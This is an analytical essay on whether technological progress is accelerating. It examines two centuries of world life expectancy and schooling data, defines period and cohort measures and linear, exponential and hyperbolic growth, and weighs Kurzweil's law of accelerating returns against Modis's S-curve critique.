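# Is technological progress accelerating? What two centuries of life expectancy and schooling show

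## What is measured, and what would count as acceleration

Technological progress is growth in what people know how to make and do. Nobody can measure it directly, so the debate over whether it is accelerating relies heavily on its results. Two of those results, how long people live and how much schooling they get, are among the few that historians can follow for about two centuries, and writers on every side cite them. Some see acceleration, some see roughly the same gain each decade, and others see a slowdown. For example, *Declining improvement in life expectancy over the generations*, from the French demographic institute INED, describes a study of 23 high-income countries in which life expectancy rose more slowly for people born after 1938 than for people born earlier in the century. Much of the disagreement arises because writers look at different measures, or at the same measure on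 different scales, and often mean different things by "accelerating".

### Life expectancy

Newspapers and governments usually quote period life expectancy, which is the average number of years newborns would live if they faced the death rates of a single calendar year at every age. The death rate at a given age is the number of deaths at that age in a year divided by the number of people of that age.

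To calculate period life expectancy at birth, Our World in Data's *Period versus cohort measures* (2023) starts with 1,000 imaginary infants in a year when 5 in every 1,000 infants die. The 995 who reach age one then face that same year's death rate for one-year-olds, and so on until nobody is left. Period life expectancy is the total number of years lived by all 1,000, divided by 1,000. The example below uses invented figures to do the same calculation with five wide age groups, for a country where many children die.

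| Age group | Deaths per 1,000 people per year | Alive at the start | Die in the group | Years lived in the group by all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 97 | 1,000 | 350 | 3,600 |
| 5–19 | 7 | 650 | 65 | 9,230 |
| 20–39 | 11 | 585 | 117 | 10,530 |
| 40–59 | 14 | 468 | 117 | 8,190 |
| 60 and over | 100 | 351 | 351 | 3,510 |
| Total | | | 1,000 | 35,060 |

Dividing 35,060 by 1,000 gives a life expectancy of 35.1 years. *Life table methods* explains that wide age groups need one input besides the death rates, which is how long people who die in a group live in it, on average, before dying. Here that is 1 year for the youngest group, 7 for the next and 10 for the rest. If a group spans n years and has a death rate m, and those who die in it live a years there on average, the share who die is nm / (1 + (n − a)m). For the under-fives that is 5 × 0.097 / (1 + 4 × 0.097), or about 35%.

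Life expectancy in the table is 35, but only 117 of the 1,000 people die between the ages of 20 and 39, while 350 die before the age of five and 351 live past 60. The average is 35 because it combines many deaths in early childhood with many in old age. Children who survive their first five years die at 53 on average, and a twenty-year-old can expect to reach 58. According to INED, the big early gains in life expectancy came mainly from better survival early in life. Saving an infant adds decades to the total years lived, while saving an eighty-year-old adds only a few years, so death rates and life expectancy can improve at quite different speeds.

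Cohort life expectancy is the average length of life of people born in one year, observed once they have died or forecast until then. It differs from the period figure because this year's newborns will turn fifty under the death rates of fifty years from now, not today's. Suppose that the share dying in each of the three middle age groups in the table has halved by the time the children in the table reach them. Those children will live about 40 years on average, although the period figure for the year of their birth was 35.

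Real gaps between period and cohort life expectancy are larger than that. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) puts the difference at around 8 to 10 years for people born in England and Wales between 1950 and 2000. For the UK in 2024, ONS's *Past and projected period and cohort life tables* (2026) gives girls a period life expectancy of 83.3 years and a cohort life expectancy of 90.2, and boys 79.4 and 86.9.

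The cohort figure estimates how long a baby born today will live, which is what most people want to know when they ask about life expectancy. But for anyone born recently, it is mostly a forecast. INED points out that by 2025, people born in 1940 could be observed over 85 years of life, and people born in 2000 over only 25. The figure of 90.2 years for British girls assumes that death rates up to the age of 90 will eventually fall by 1.1% a year. ONS gets 87.1 years if it assumes a fall of 0.5%, and 94.0 if it assumes 1.9%. That range is as wide as the gap between the period and cohort figures. Cohort life expectancy for recent births therefore rests largely on an assumption about future progress, which makes it hard to use as evidence on whether progress is speeding up. Figures for people born in the nineteenth century don't have this problem, because those people have all died.

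The period figure has a different fault. It is calculated as if people would live their whole lives under that year's conditions, so it drops during a war or an epidemic. The recovery afterwards then looks like a burst of progress, so a careful reader ignores these spikes.

World average life expectancy can rise quickly just because poor countries adopt what rich ones already have. Demographers who want to track the frontier instead use best-practice life expectancy, the highest national life expectancy recorded in a given year.

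### Schooling

Schooling has no single standard measure. The oldest of the common ones is the literacy rate, which Right to Education Initiative's *Adult literacy rate* defines as the percentage of people aged 15 and over who can read and write, with understanding, a short simple statement about their everyday life. This measure classes each person as either literate or illiterate, and the United Nations' *Youth/adult literacy rate* acknowledges that this leaves out a continuum of skill. The rate also can't go above 100%.

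The gross enrolment ratio divides the number of pupils at a given level of school, whatever their age, by the number of children of the official age for that level. It can exceed 100%, which Right to Education Initiative's *Gross enrolment ratio* attributes to pupils who started early or late or who are repeating a grade. The net enrolment rate avoids this by counting only pupils of the official age.

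Expected years of schooling converts enrolment rates into a number of years. The French statistics office, Insee, adds up the enrolment rates at every age from 2 to 29, so an age at which 80% of people attend school contributes 0.8 of a year. Like period life expectancy, the measure describes an imaginary child who experiences a single year's rates at every age. The true figure for a real generation is known only when its members have finished studying.

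Mean years of schooling is the average number of years of formal education that adults, usually those aged 25 and over, have completed. Statisticians take each person's highest completed level from a census or survey and convert it into years, as Our World in Data's *Years of schooling* (2025) describes. Someone who finished high school counts for roughly 12. Years spent repeating a grade don't count.

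Enrolment rates and expected years describe today's pupils, while literacy and mean years describe adults, many of whom left school decades ago. An eighty-year-old in the 2023 figures learned to read around 1950. The United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Index and its components* (2025) gives 13.0 expected years and 8.8 mean years for the world in 2023. In Ethiopia the two figures are 9.2 and 2.4. In Kyrgyzstan, where long schooling has been normal for generations, they are 12.7 and 12.1.

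The lag can mislead anyone looking for acceleration. If a country without schools put every child aged 6 to 13 into a classroom one year and kept doing so, expected years of schooling would jump from 0 to 8 at once. Mean years would stay at zero for more than a decade, until the oldest of those children turned 25, and then climb for about half a century as schooled adults replaced unschooled ones. A reader who had only the figures for mean years would see decades of steady progress, even though schooling had expanded abruptly in a single year.

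### Three shapes of growth, two meanings of "accelerating"

If a measure rises from 40 to 42.4 in ten years, its growth could be linear, exponential or hyperbolic. Linear growth adds the same absolute amount in each period, and exponential growth adds the same percentage. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with the level reached, so the curve approaches infinity at a finite date. With a starting level x₀ and time t, the formulas are x₀ + bt for linear growth, x₀(1 + g)^t for exponential growth and, for the simplest hyperbola, x₀ / (1 − t/T), where T is that finite date. After the same first decade, the three curves continue as follows.

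| Years elapsed | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| 50 | 52 | 53.5 | 55.8 |
| 100 | 64 | 71.6 | 92.2 |
| 150 | 76 | 95.9 | 265 |
| 200 | 88 | 128.3 | no value: infinite at about year 177 |

After fifty years the three curves are still less than four units apart, a gap that a bad epidemic or a patchy census could hide, so two centuries of data are much more useful than fifty years. Nobody expects people to live to 265 when the hyperbola predicts they will. A hyperbola can describe only a limited period of history, and anyone who fits one should explain what ends that period.

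If the linear column is read as years of life, a constant gain of 2.4 years a decade is 6% a decade from a level of 40, since 2.4 / 40 = 0.06. Getting from 40 to 80 at that pace takes about 167 years, and from 80 the same 2.4 years is only 3% a decade. It is therefore correct to say either that progress was steady over the whole period, counting in years, or that it halved, counting in percentages.

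"Accelerating" can mean that the absolute gains are getting larger or that the percentage rate is rising. For anything that is growing, the second test is harder to pass. If life expectancy starts at 40 and gains 2.4 years a decade, it is growing by 6% a decade. To keep up that rate at a level of 80, it would have to gain 4.8 years a decade. Any gain between 2.4 and 4.8 years would be an acceleration in the first sense and a slowdown in the second. For example, 3.6 years a decade is 50% more than the original gain, but a rate of only 4.5%. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms while its percentage rate stays constant. Hyperbolic growth accelerates in both senses, and linear growth in neither.

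Percentage gains in life expectancy also depend on where zero is set. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set it at 20 years, on the grounds that no country in the twentieth century had a life expectancy below that. Measured from there, the same gain of 2.4 years is 12% when life expectancy starts at 40 and 4% when it starts at 80. Instead of percentages, some writers use an achievement scale, which counts a gain as larger the closer the starting level is to an assumed upper limit.

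The two meanings of acceleration sometimes agree. The Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income in a number between 0 and 1, grew worldwide by 0.69% a year in the 1990s, 0.83% in the 2000s and 0.52% from 2010 to 2023, according to UNDP. In absolute terms, the gains were about 0.0043, 0.0056 and 0.0038 a year. By either measure, growth sped up and then slowed down. But the last period includes the COVID-19 pandemic, when the index was flat between 2020 and 2021, and thirty-three years is a short period compared with two centuries.

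### Why not measure technology itself?

Economists usually use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, as a proxy for technology. To estimate its growth, they take the growth of output, subtract what extra labour and capital can account for, and attribute the remainder to better methods. If output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and hours worked by 1%, and capital earns a third of all income, the inputs account for about 1.7 percentage points of output growth and TFP has grown by about 1.3%. The remainder also includes everything else that affects measured output, such as good harvests and statistical errors.

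Output is hard to measure because an economy produces things as different as shirts, operations and phone calls. The only practical way to add them together is in money, and the total then has to be adjusted for changes in prices. Even for present-day incomes, this takes a lot of data. The figures that UNDP uses depend on price deflators and on surveys that collect thousands of prices, the latest of which covers 176 economies. Comparisons across two centuries are much harder because some products, such as penicillin, did not exist in 1850 and so have no price from that year to compare.

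The main reason to use life expectancy and years of schooling alongside TFP is that they come in physical units and need no price index. A year of life is as long now as it was in 1850, though a year of schooling is a less consistent unit because pupils can learn a lot or very little in one. Learning-adjusted years of schooling are an attempt to correct for this by scaling the years by how much pupils learn, as measured by tests. Neither measure isolates technology, however, because a country can raise both by spending more on methods that were already well known.

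## The record since 1800: life expectancy, schooling and related measures

### World life expectancy

In 1800 the world's average life expectancy was about 28.5 years, and no region was above 40, according to *Introduction: Histories of Health*, an overview in the journal *Historical Life Course Studies*. By 1900 the average had risen to 32. The historian James Riley (2005) compiled the early estimates from studies of individual countries in *Estimates of Regional and Global Life Expectancy, 1800–2001*, with a bibliography of more than 700 sources. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* uses Riley's regional estimates for years before 1950 and United Nations figures after that.

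StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World* (2026) reports the UN's figure for world life expectancy in 1950 as 46.4 years. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives 73.3 years for 2024 and a gain of 8.4 years since 1995, which implies 64.9 years in 1995. The 2024 figure is a projection, since that edition's estimates stop at 2023, when the average was 73.2.

The other large set of estimates comes from the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), a research programme led from the University of Washington. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates* (GBD 2023 Demographics Collaborators, 2025) puts global life expectancy at 51.2 years for women and 47.9 for men in 1950, and 76.3 and 71.5 in 2023. A companion study, *Global, regional, and national trends in the morbidity gap and contributing diseases* (Hay, Nam and colleagues, 2026), estimates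 that people in 1990 could expect to spend 8.8 years, or 13.6% of their lives, in poor health. Dividing 8.8 by 13.6% gives a life expectancy of about 65 for 1990. The same calculation for 2023 gives about 74.

COVID-19 interrupted the rise in life expectancy. On the UN's figures, the world average fell from 72.6 years in 2019 to a low of 70.9 during the pandemic. The World Health Organization put the loss between 2019 and 2021 at 1.8 years, according to Millennium Post's *Pandemic fallout cuts global life expectancy by nearly two years*, and GBD's estimate is 1.6 years for women and 2.1 for men. The sources differ more on the recovery. Human Progress' *Life expectancy is returning to pre-pandemic levels* reports UN figures of 72.6 years for 2022 and 73.2 for 2023. On GBD's figures, life expectancy in 2023 was the same as in 2019 for women and 0.1 years higher for men. If life expectancy had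 kept rising after 2019 at its pace since 1995, it would have reached about 73.9 years in 2023, about eight months more than even the UN's figure.

A larger setback came between 1958 and 1960, when world life expectancy fell by about 3.8 years during the famine of China's Great Leap Forward.

### Schooling and literacy

The schooling record starts later. Morrisson and Murtin (2007), in *Education inequalities and the Kuznets curves*, estimated the average schooling of the world's population aged 15 to 65 from 1870 to 2000. The average rose by three years between 1870 and 1960 and by another three between 1960 and 2000, when it was 6.7 times as high as in 1870. This implies an average of 6 / 5.7, or about 1.05 years, in 1870, about 4 years in 1960 and about 7 in 2000.

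The economists Jong-Wha Lee and Hanol Lee published a second long series in 2016. The dataset's web page, Barro-Lee's *Long-term Data*, describes estimates for 111 countries at five-year intervals, with enrolment from 1820 and adults' schooling from 1870 to 2010. The website Human Progress gives a world average of about 0.5 years of schooling in 1870 for people aged 25 to 64, and 8.56 years in 2010 for an unstated age group.

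UNDP puts average schooling at 8.8 years in 2023, but comparing that with the 8.56 years for 2010 may understate the gain. UNDP's average includes people over 64, who grew up when schools were scarcer, and the 2010 figure may leave them out, as the 1870 figure does. Robert Barro and Jong-Wha Lee, who produced the 2010 estimate, projected 10.52 years for 2040, which would be a gain of about 0.65 years a decade.

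Average years of schooling do not show how many people had none. Morrisson and Murtin estimate that about three-quarters of people had never been to school in 1870, and about a quarter in 2000. Their figures suggest that the share was roughly 49% in 1960, when 15% had at least some secondary schooling and about 36% had only primary schooling. The share without schooling fell by about 3 percentage points a decade from 1870 to 1960 and by about 6 points a decade from then to 2000.

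Literacy data goes back furthest. About 12% of the world's adults could read and write in 1820 and roughly 87% can today, according to DataHub's *A History of Global Living Conditions*, which repackages data from Our World in Data. Literacy differs from school attendance, since some people learn to read at home and some leave school unable to read. Still, most adults in the nineteenth century were illiterate and had never been to school.

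### The pace in each period

The table below converts these levels into rates, with compound growth per decade in the last column. The life expectancy figures come from the overview for 1800, Riley for 1900 and the UN from 1950 on. The two schooling rows that start from a higher level use Morrisson and Murtin's figures, and the row that starts from a lower level uses Human Progress's figures for 1870 and 2010.

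| Measure | Period | Start and end | Gain per decade | Growth per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 1800–1900 | 28.5 to 32.0 | 0.35 | 1.2% |
| | 1900–1950 | 32.0 to 46.4 | 2.9 | 7.7% |
| | 1950–1995 | 46.4 to 64.9 | 4.1 | 7.7% |
| | 1995–2019 | 64.9 to 72.6 | 3.2 | 4.8% |
| | 2019–2023 | 72.6 to 73.2 | 1.5 | 2.1% |
| Mean years of schooling, higher estimate for 1870 | 1870–1960 | 1.05 to 4.05 | 0.33 | 16% |
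| | 1960–2000 | 4.05 to 7.05 | 0.75 | 15% |
| Mean years of schooling, lower estimate for 1870 | 1870–2010 | 0.5 to 8.56 | 0.58 | 22% |
| Adult literacy (%) | 1820–2023 | 12 to 87 | 3.7 points | 10% |

World life expectancy gained the most years per decade between 1950 and 1995. The pace was more than ten times that of the nineteenth century and about 40% above that of 1900 to 1950. After 1995 the pace fell by about a fifth, even before the pandemic. In percentage terms, the growth rate jumped around 1900, held at 7.7% a decade until 1995 and then fell, so the mid-century acceleration appears only when the gains are measured in years.

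The pace of change varied a good deal within these long periods. According to EncycloSearch, an online encyclopedia, Riley found rapid gains between 1920 and 1950, largely before antibiotics and modern vaccines were available, and especially rapid gains just after the Second World War. Riley considered both bursts still unexplained.

The flat 7.7% is also less certain than it looks, because it depends on the estimate used for 1950. GBD's estimates for that year average about 49.5 years across the two sexes, about three years above the UN's. Using 49.5, life expectancy would have gained 3.5 years a decade from 1900 to 1950, 3.8 from 1950 to 1990 and 3.2 from 1990 to 2019, so the absolute acceleration after 1950 nearly disappears. The percentage rates become 9.1%, 6.9% and 4.7%, which would mean that percentage growth has been slowing since the middle of the century. This comparison is a little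 unfair to Riley, whose early estimates are consistent with the UN's level and not with GBD's. Anyone who claims that the trend changed in 1950 needs to say which of the two estimates they are using.

Schooling has a clearer turning point. Morrisson and Murtin date the acceleration to 1950, after which the world average rose by a constant 0.7 years a decade, about double the earlier pace. In percentage terms there was no acceleration, since the two growth rates, 16% and 15% a decade, are too close to tell apart given how much the inputs have been rounded.

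### Countries in the lead and countries catching up

Norway had the highest life expectancy of any country in 1950, at 72.3 years, according to Our World in Data. The world as a whole passed that level in 2019. By then Japan had the highest life expectancy, at close to 85 years (Roser 2020, *Life Expectancy*).

The highest national life expectancy rose by about 12.5 years between 1950 and 2019, or 1.8 years a decade, while the world average rose by 26 years, or 3.8 a decade. The gap between them shrank from 26 years to 12, so roughly half of the world's gain since 1950 came from catching up with the leader. This half is weak evidence about the pace of invention, because it mostly required countries to adopt things that already worked elsewhere.

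In the nineteenth century, by contrast, average life expectancy barely rose worldwide, but a few countries were already moving ahead. In 1870, life expectancy was 45 for Swedish men and 49 for Swedish women, while the world average was somewhere between 28.5 and 32. The gain of 0.35 years a decade in the table therefore understates progress in the leading countries, because most of the world's people lived elsewhere. According to EncycloSearch's summary of Riley, life expectancy in most countries was between 25 and 35 when it began to rise, and it rose faster in countries that started later.

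Schooling spread differently. In 1870, Western Europe and what Morrisson and Murtin call its offshoots, such as the United States and Canada, averaged a little over 3 years of schooling, while Africa and South Asia averaged less than 0.25. By 2000, the averages were about 11 and 4 years. The ratio between top and bottom had fallen from 30:1 to about 3:1, but the gap had widened from 3 years to 7 because the leaders gained about twice as many years as the countries at the bottom.

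Japan, Korea and Taiwan caught up with Western Europe in schooling, and Eastern Europe came close. China, Latin America and the Asian countries outside the poorest group rose from roughly one year or less to about 6.6 years. But the average gap between the groups stayed the same after the war, so every group was gaining years at a similar pace. The faster growth of world schooling after 1950 was therefore broad and fully included the leaders. In life expectancy, by contrast, the leaders rose at half the pace of the average.

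### How historians made the early figures

Nobody counted the world's deaths in 1800. In much of Europe the best record is the parish register, in which the clergy entered baptisms and burials. Historians add up the entries, correct for people the church missed and estimate how many people were alive. E. A. Wrigley and R. S. Schofield did this for England. *A Brief Overview of the Health Transition* (2015) reports that their estimates of life expectancy between 1541 and 1871 range from 27.8 to 41.7 years, with the highest in 1581 to 1585. Life expectancy before industrialisation rose and fell with epidemics and harvests, so the choice of starting year greatly affects the measured trend.

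Estimates of life expectancy also depend on the choice of place. *Estimates of Life Expectancy in Various High Mortality Populations* lists a life expectancy of 41 for England in 1841 and 26 for Liverpool in the same year, so an estimate for the country based only on Liverpool's records would be 15 years too low. The evidence for most of Asia and Africa in 1800 is thinner than one city's records, and a world average depends heavily on those continents because most people lived there. *Patterns of Death, 1800–2020* (Davenport, 2021) puts the world average in 1800 at "perhaps 30 years". Using 30 instead of 28.5 reduces the gain over the nineteenth century from 3.5 years to 2.

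However, no plausible error removes the acceleration around 1900. Life expectancy rose by 2.9 years a decade from 1900 to 1950. To have risen that fast in the nineteenth century, it would have had to be about 3 years in 1800. To have matched the later period's growth rate of 7.7% a decade, it would have had to be about 15, well below the 21 years that the list just mentioned gives for the Stone Age. The figure for 1900 could be wrong too, but even if the true value was 37 rather than 32, the pace still more than doubled.

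After 1950 the uncertainty is smaller, though larger than the published error margins suggest. GBD gives a 95% range of 47.4 to 48.4 years for men in 1950. The UN's figure for both sexes is 46.4, which is below that range even though women lived longer than men. The disagreement comes from how statisticians estimate deaths in countries without reliable death registration. They have usually relied on model life tables, which take the typical pattern of deaths by age from places with good records and apply it to places without them. GBD dropped these tables in its 2023 edition and fitted one statistical model directly to 24,025 data sources. Its new estimates of death rates in sub-Saharan Africa for 1950 to 2021 were 87% higher on average than its earlier ones at ages 5 to 14, and 13% lower at ages 50 and over. Revisions this large make it hard to put much weight on a difference of a few tenths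 of a year between one decade and the next.

The early schooling figures are estimated from past enrolments. A person who was 60 in 1870 was 10 in 1820, so the schooling of adults in 1870 depends on how many children were in school over the previous half-century. If half the children born in a given year attended primary school for six years, people born that year average three years of schooling throughout their lives. Morrisson and Murtin calculated this average for each birth year from enrolment counts, age pyramids, and dropout and grade-repetition rates, then averaged across everyone aged 15 to 65. They could not go back beyond 1870 because no country has usable enrolment figures from before about 1820.

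Western European enrolment statistics begin between 1820 and 1840, but those of poorer countries often begin in 1920 or later. Morrisson and Murtin filled the gap by assuming that enrolment in countries without early data started at 1% or 0.1% in 1820 and grew steadily to the first recorded value. They argue that this does little harm because the first recorded values are mostly under 1%, so enrolment was close to zero at both ends of the gap. This argument is reasonable for years of schooling but weak for percentage growth, because a starting value of 1% is ten times as high as one of 0.1%.

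Lee and Lee's dataset uses censuses, surveys and the founding dates of schools. Founding dates are useful where enrolment counts are missing, because enrolment at a given level can't have started before the first school of that level opened. They don't show how many pupils attended, and they leave out teaching outside formal schools.

Morrisson and Murtin put average schooling in 1870 at 1.05 years, about twice Human Progress's figure of 0.5. The difference in age groups explains little of this gap. To account for it alone, people aged 15 to 24 would have needed more than two years of schooling on average, when their elders had half a year. A better explanation is that the two series have different estimates for particular countries. Morrisson and Murtin give China and Japan about a year each, on the grounds that some 35% of men and 5% of women could read and write 1,500 characters, which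 takes three or four years to learn. Human Progress describes schooling in Asia at the time as negligible. It also puts France and Britain below one year in 1870, while Morrisson and Murtin's average for Western Europe and its offshoots is above three.

Lowering the 1870 estimate from 1.05 years of schooling to 0.5 raises the absolute gain between 1870 and 1960 only slightly, from 0.33 to 0.39 years a decade, which is still about half the later pace. But it raises the growth rate for that period from 16% to 26% a decade, so what looked like constant exponential growth becomes a marked slowdown after 1960. Claims about percentage growth in schooling are therefore only as reliable as the 1870 estimate, which is poor.

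A change in data sources may also have exaggerated the acceleration that Morrisson and Murtin report. They compiled their own figures up to 1960 and took later ones from other economists. The acceleration began a decade before that switch, which suggests that it is real. To check their method, they compared their estimates for the United States with the 1940 census. They estimated that 61.2% of people had only primary schooling, 27.5% had secondary and 11.3% had higher education, while the census figures were 62.9%, 26.7% and 10.4%. The estimates are close, but the United States had far better records than most of the world.

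### Child deaths, height and years in good health

Other measures help to check the main series. DataHub's figures show that about 43 of every 100 children died before the age of five in 1800, and fewer than 4 in 2023. Life expectancy also rose at every other age, according to Our World in Data. GBD's age-standardised death rate, which removes the effect of an ageing population, fell by two-thirds between 1950 and 2023, or about 1.5% a year. The number of deaths per year rose by 35% over the same period only because the population grew and aged.

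Adult height, which reflects food and illness in childhood, is another measure with a long record, because armies measured their recruits long before anyone surveyed living standards. The OECD's *How Was Life?* includes it among ten dimensions of well-being since 1820, alongside life expectancy, education and real wages. It covers 25 major countries and eight regions, together more than 80% of the world's population. Its life expectancy figures have almost complete coverage after 1950 but become sparser further back, so they share the weaknesses of the other early estimates.

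None of these measures shows whether people spend the added years in good health. Healthy life expectancy is meant to. It is life expectancy minus the time lost to illness and disability, with a year of severe disability counting for more than a year of mild back pain. Hay and colleagues call the difference between the two measures the morbidity gap. They found that it widened from 8.8 years in 1990 to 10.7 in 2023, probably growing in 203 of 204 countries and territories. The size of the gap in either year is uncertain by several years in both directions, but the increase of 1.9 years is more certain, with a 95% range of 1.3 to 2.6.

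The result counts against the physician James Fries's 1980 prediction that prevention would delay disability more than death, confining ill health to a short period at the end of life. Instead, the gap grew throughout adult life. More than half of it comes from conditions that seldom kill, such as low back pain, depression, anxiety and hearing loss, along with injuries from falls. The gap is widest where people live longest. Poor health took up 15.7% of the average life in the richest countries in 2023, compared with 14.5% worldwide (Euronews, *People are living longer but not healthier, study finds*, 2026).

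People still have more healthy years than they used to. On GBD's figures, life expectancy rose by about 9 years between 1990 and 2023, while the morbidity gap widened by 1.9 years. Healthy life expectancy rose by about 7 years, from roughly 56 to 63. Per decade, people gained 2.2 healthy years and 2.8 years of life, so life expectancy alone overstates the recent gain in healthy life by about a quarter.

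## The case that progress is accelerating

People who think technological progress is speeding up usually have a feedback loop in mind. In one version, each generation of tools helps engineers build the next one faster. In another, a larger population has more ideas, and those ideas allow the population to grow further. The best-known advocate of the first version is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects it to lead around 2045 to a "singularity", when technology changes too fast for unaided humans to follow.

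### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) begins with the fact that people use the products of one stage of technology to create the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004, they were using computers to work out much of the next computer's design (Kurzweil, in Edge's *What's Your Law?*, 2004). If computing power is proportional to what engineers know about building computers, and this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, then both grow exponentially.

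Kurzweil adds a second feedback loop, in which people spend more on developing a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. If knowledge grows in proportion to computing power multiplied by spending, its percentage growth rate is proportional to spending. When spending grows exponentially, so does that growth rate. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth.

In the last step of his argument, Kurzweil accepts that any particular method follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off as it reaches its limits. But he argues that a new method then takes over. Integrated circuits were the fifth such technology in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Over that sequence, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

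Kurzweil thinks technology as a whole behaves like this, with its rate of progress doubling every decade. The first decade of this century would then bring 20 years of progress at the pace of 2000, the second 40, and the tenth 10,240, for a total of about 20,000 years. This figure is much less solid than the ones for computing, because the general rate of progress depends on which inventions someone counts as major shifts, whereas calculations per second per dollar is a defined quantity.

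Later data support only part of the computing claim. In the formula that Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century machines, the doubling time falls from about 4 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and 11 months in 2023. But his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, and says that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. The old formula implies a gain of about 220,000 times by 2023. Computing power per dollar kept growing exponentially for decades, through several changes of technology, which is an impressive success for the law. But the growth rate stopped rising, so the prediction of double-exponential growth failed.

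### Are the exponentials really S-curves?

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis thinks the simple exponential will fail too. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that exponential growth in nature always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. The standard S-curve is the logistic, X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))), where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. It grows at a rate proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come. Early on, the growth still to come hardly changes, so the curve looks exponential.

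When a logistic curve has reached a share p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by a fraction p / (1 − p). The difference is 15% when p is 13%, which is where Modis considers the two curves become easy to tell apart. A trend that still looks exponential could therefore rise at least sevenfold. To get an upper limit, Modis also assumes that a growing technology has no serious effect on society until it reaches roughly a tenth of its final size. In his examples, the ceiling is never more than 14 times the level at which the effects became serious.

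That premise looks wrong for computing. Computers had already transformed offices and communications by 2012, and a sixteen-month doubling time implies that computing power per dollar rose about 300-fold between then and 2023.

Modis also answers Kurzweil's point about new technologies taking over. He argues that a series of S-curves can itself form one large S-curve, as happened with the discovery of stable chemical elements, which came in four waves over three centuries. This is plausible, but it helps little unless someone can estimate the large curve's height in advance. Modis's own population figures show how hard that is. An S-curve fitted to the years 1900–2009 was already flattening, while one fitted to the past two thousand years has a ceiling of 1,750 billion people.

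His forecast for the internet was also too low. Outside the United States and the European Union, he expected the share of people online to reach 33% within ten years and then stall for about a decade. By 2022, around two-thirds of the world's people had a smartphone, according to Live Forever Club's summary of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. Modis is surely right that no physical quantity grows exponentially forever, but that does not tell us whether the ceiling is seven times the present level or a million times.

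### Testing the law on lives and schools

The upper limits are much easier to see for measures of human welfare. Kurzweil says that his law is driving exponential improvement in a wide range of them, and one chapter of his 2024 book is titled "Life Is Getting Exponentially Better". Live Forever Club quotes some of its evidence, including a world literacy rate of nearly 87% and a life expectancy that has doubled in two centuries and nearly tripled in a thousand years.

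Taken at face value, the life expectancy figures show acceleration. Life expectancy doubled in the last 200 years, which is growth of 3.5% a decade. If it tripled over the whole thousand years, it grew only 1.5-fold in the first eight hundred, or about 0.5% a decade. The growth rate therefore rose sevenfold. But a doubling time of 200 years is 150 times as long as the sixteen months Kurzweil gives for computing, so the two seem unlikely to be the same process.

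Singularity Weblog's *Do you want to live forever?* makes the case with a more detailed list of life expectancies: 30 years in Europe in 1400, 37 in Europe and the United States in 1800, 48 in the United States in 1900 and 78 there in 2002. Life expectancy rose by 0.2 years per decade over the first interval, 1.1 over the second and 2.9 over the third. The percentage gain per decade also rose, from 0.5% to 2.6% to 4.9%. The figures for 1900 and later agree with *Human Longevity in Historical Perspective*, in which the demographer John Wilmoth gives 45 to 50 years for industrialised countries in 1900 and around 80 for the healthiest countries a little over a century later.

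However, the last interval on the list is a century long, and the pace of progress changed within it. After 1950, the highest national life expectancy rose by less than 2 years per decade, and growth in the world average also slowed after 1995. The list is good evidence that progress sped up around 1900, but not that it was still speeding up in 2002.

Kurzweil has also made forecasts that depend on the acceleration continuing. In 1999 he predicted a life expectancy of over 100 by 2019. Japan had the world's highest life expectancy in 2019, at close to 85. He now expects people who look after their health to reach longevity escape velocity between 2029 and 2035, according to Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*. At that point, their remaining life expectancy would rise by at least a year per calendar year.

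Literacy is a different kind of test because it can't exceed 100%. *The history and future of everybody* (Roser, 2016) puts the world literacy rate at 21% in 1870, 33% in 1930 and 85% in 2014. Its growth sped up from about 8% a decade before 1930 to 12% a decade after. But at 12% a decade, literacy would go from 85% to 100% in about fourteen years, so exponential growth had to end soon after 2014. The nearly 87% that Kurzweil reports is barely higher than the 2014 figure.

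A graph of such a measure can easily mislead. Exponential growth appears as a straight line only on a logarithmic scale, like the one Kurzweil uses for computing. If literacy rises in a straight line on an ordinary scale, from 20% to 80% over 120 years, the improvement looks dramatic, but the growth rate per decade falls from 25% to less than 7%.

Average schooling since 1950 fits this description. Morrisson and Murtin's constant gain of 0.7 years a decade is 17% growth when the world average is four years of schooling and 10% when it is seven. Kurzweil's stronger evidence on education in 2005 was a tenfold rise in American school spending per pupil over 120 years and a hundredfold rise in the number of college students. Those increases could well be exponential, but they measure how much money and how many people go into education, and a tenfold rise in spending doesn't mean pupils learn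 ten times as much.

Kurzweil could reply that technology is accelerating but gains get harder to make near a ceiling. If saving an eighty-year-old is harder than saving an infant, technology may have to improve faster and faster just to keep life expectancy rising at the same pace. That is possible, but a constant rise would fit equally well with technology that improves steadily and gains that don't get harder, so life expectancy can't be evidence for the acceleration.

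In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann uses the same kind of evidence to argue that progress has slowed. He compares his own life, which began in 1956, with that of his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, most vaccines and all antibiotics, while he mainly saw the spread of computers. During her lifetime, child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80%.

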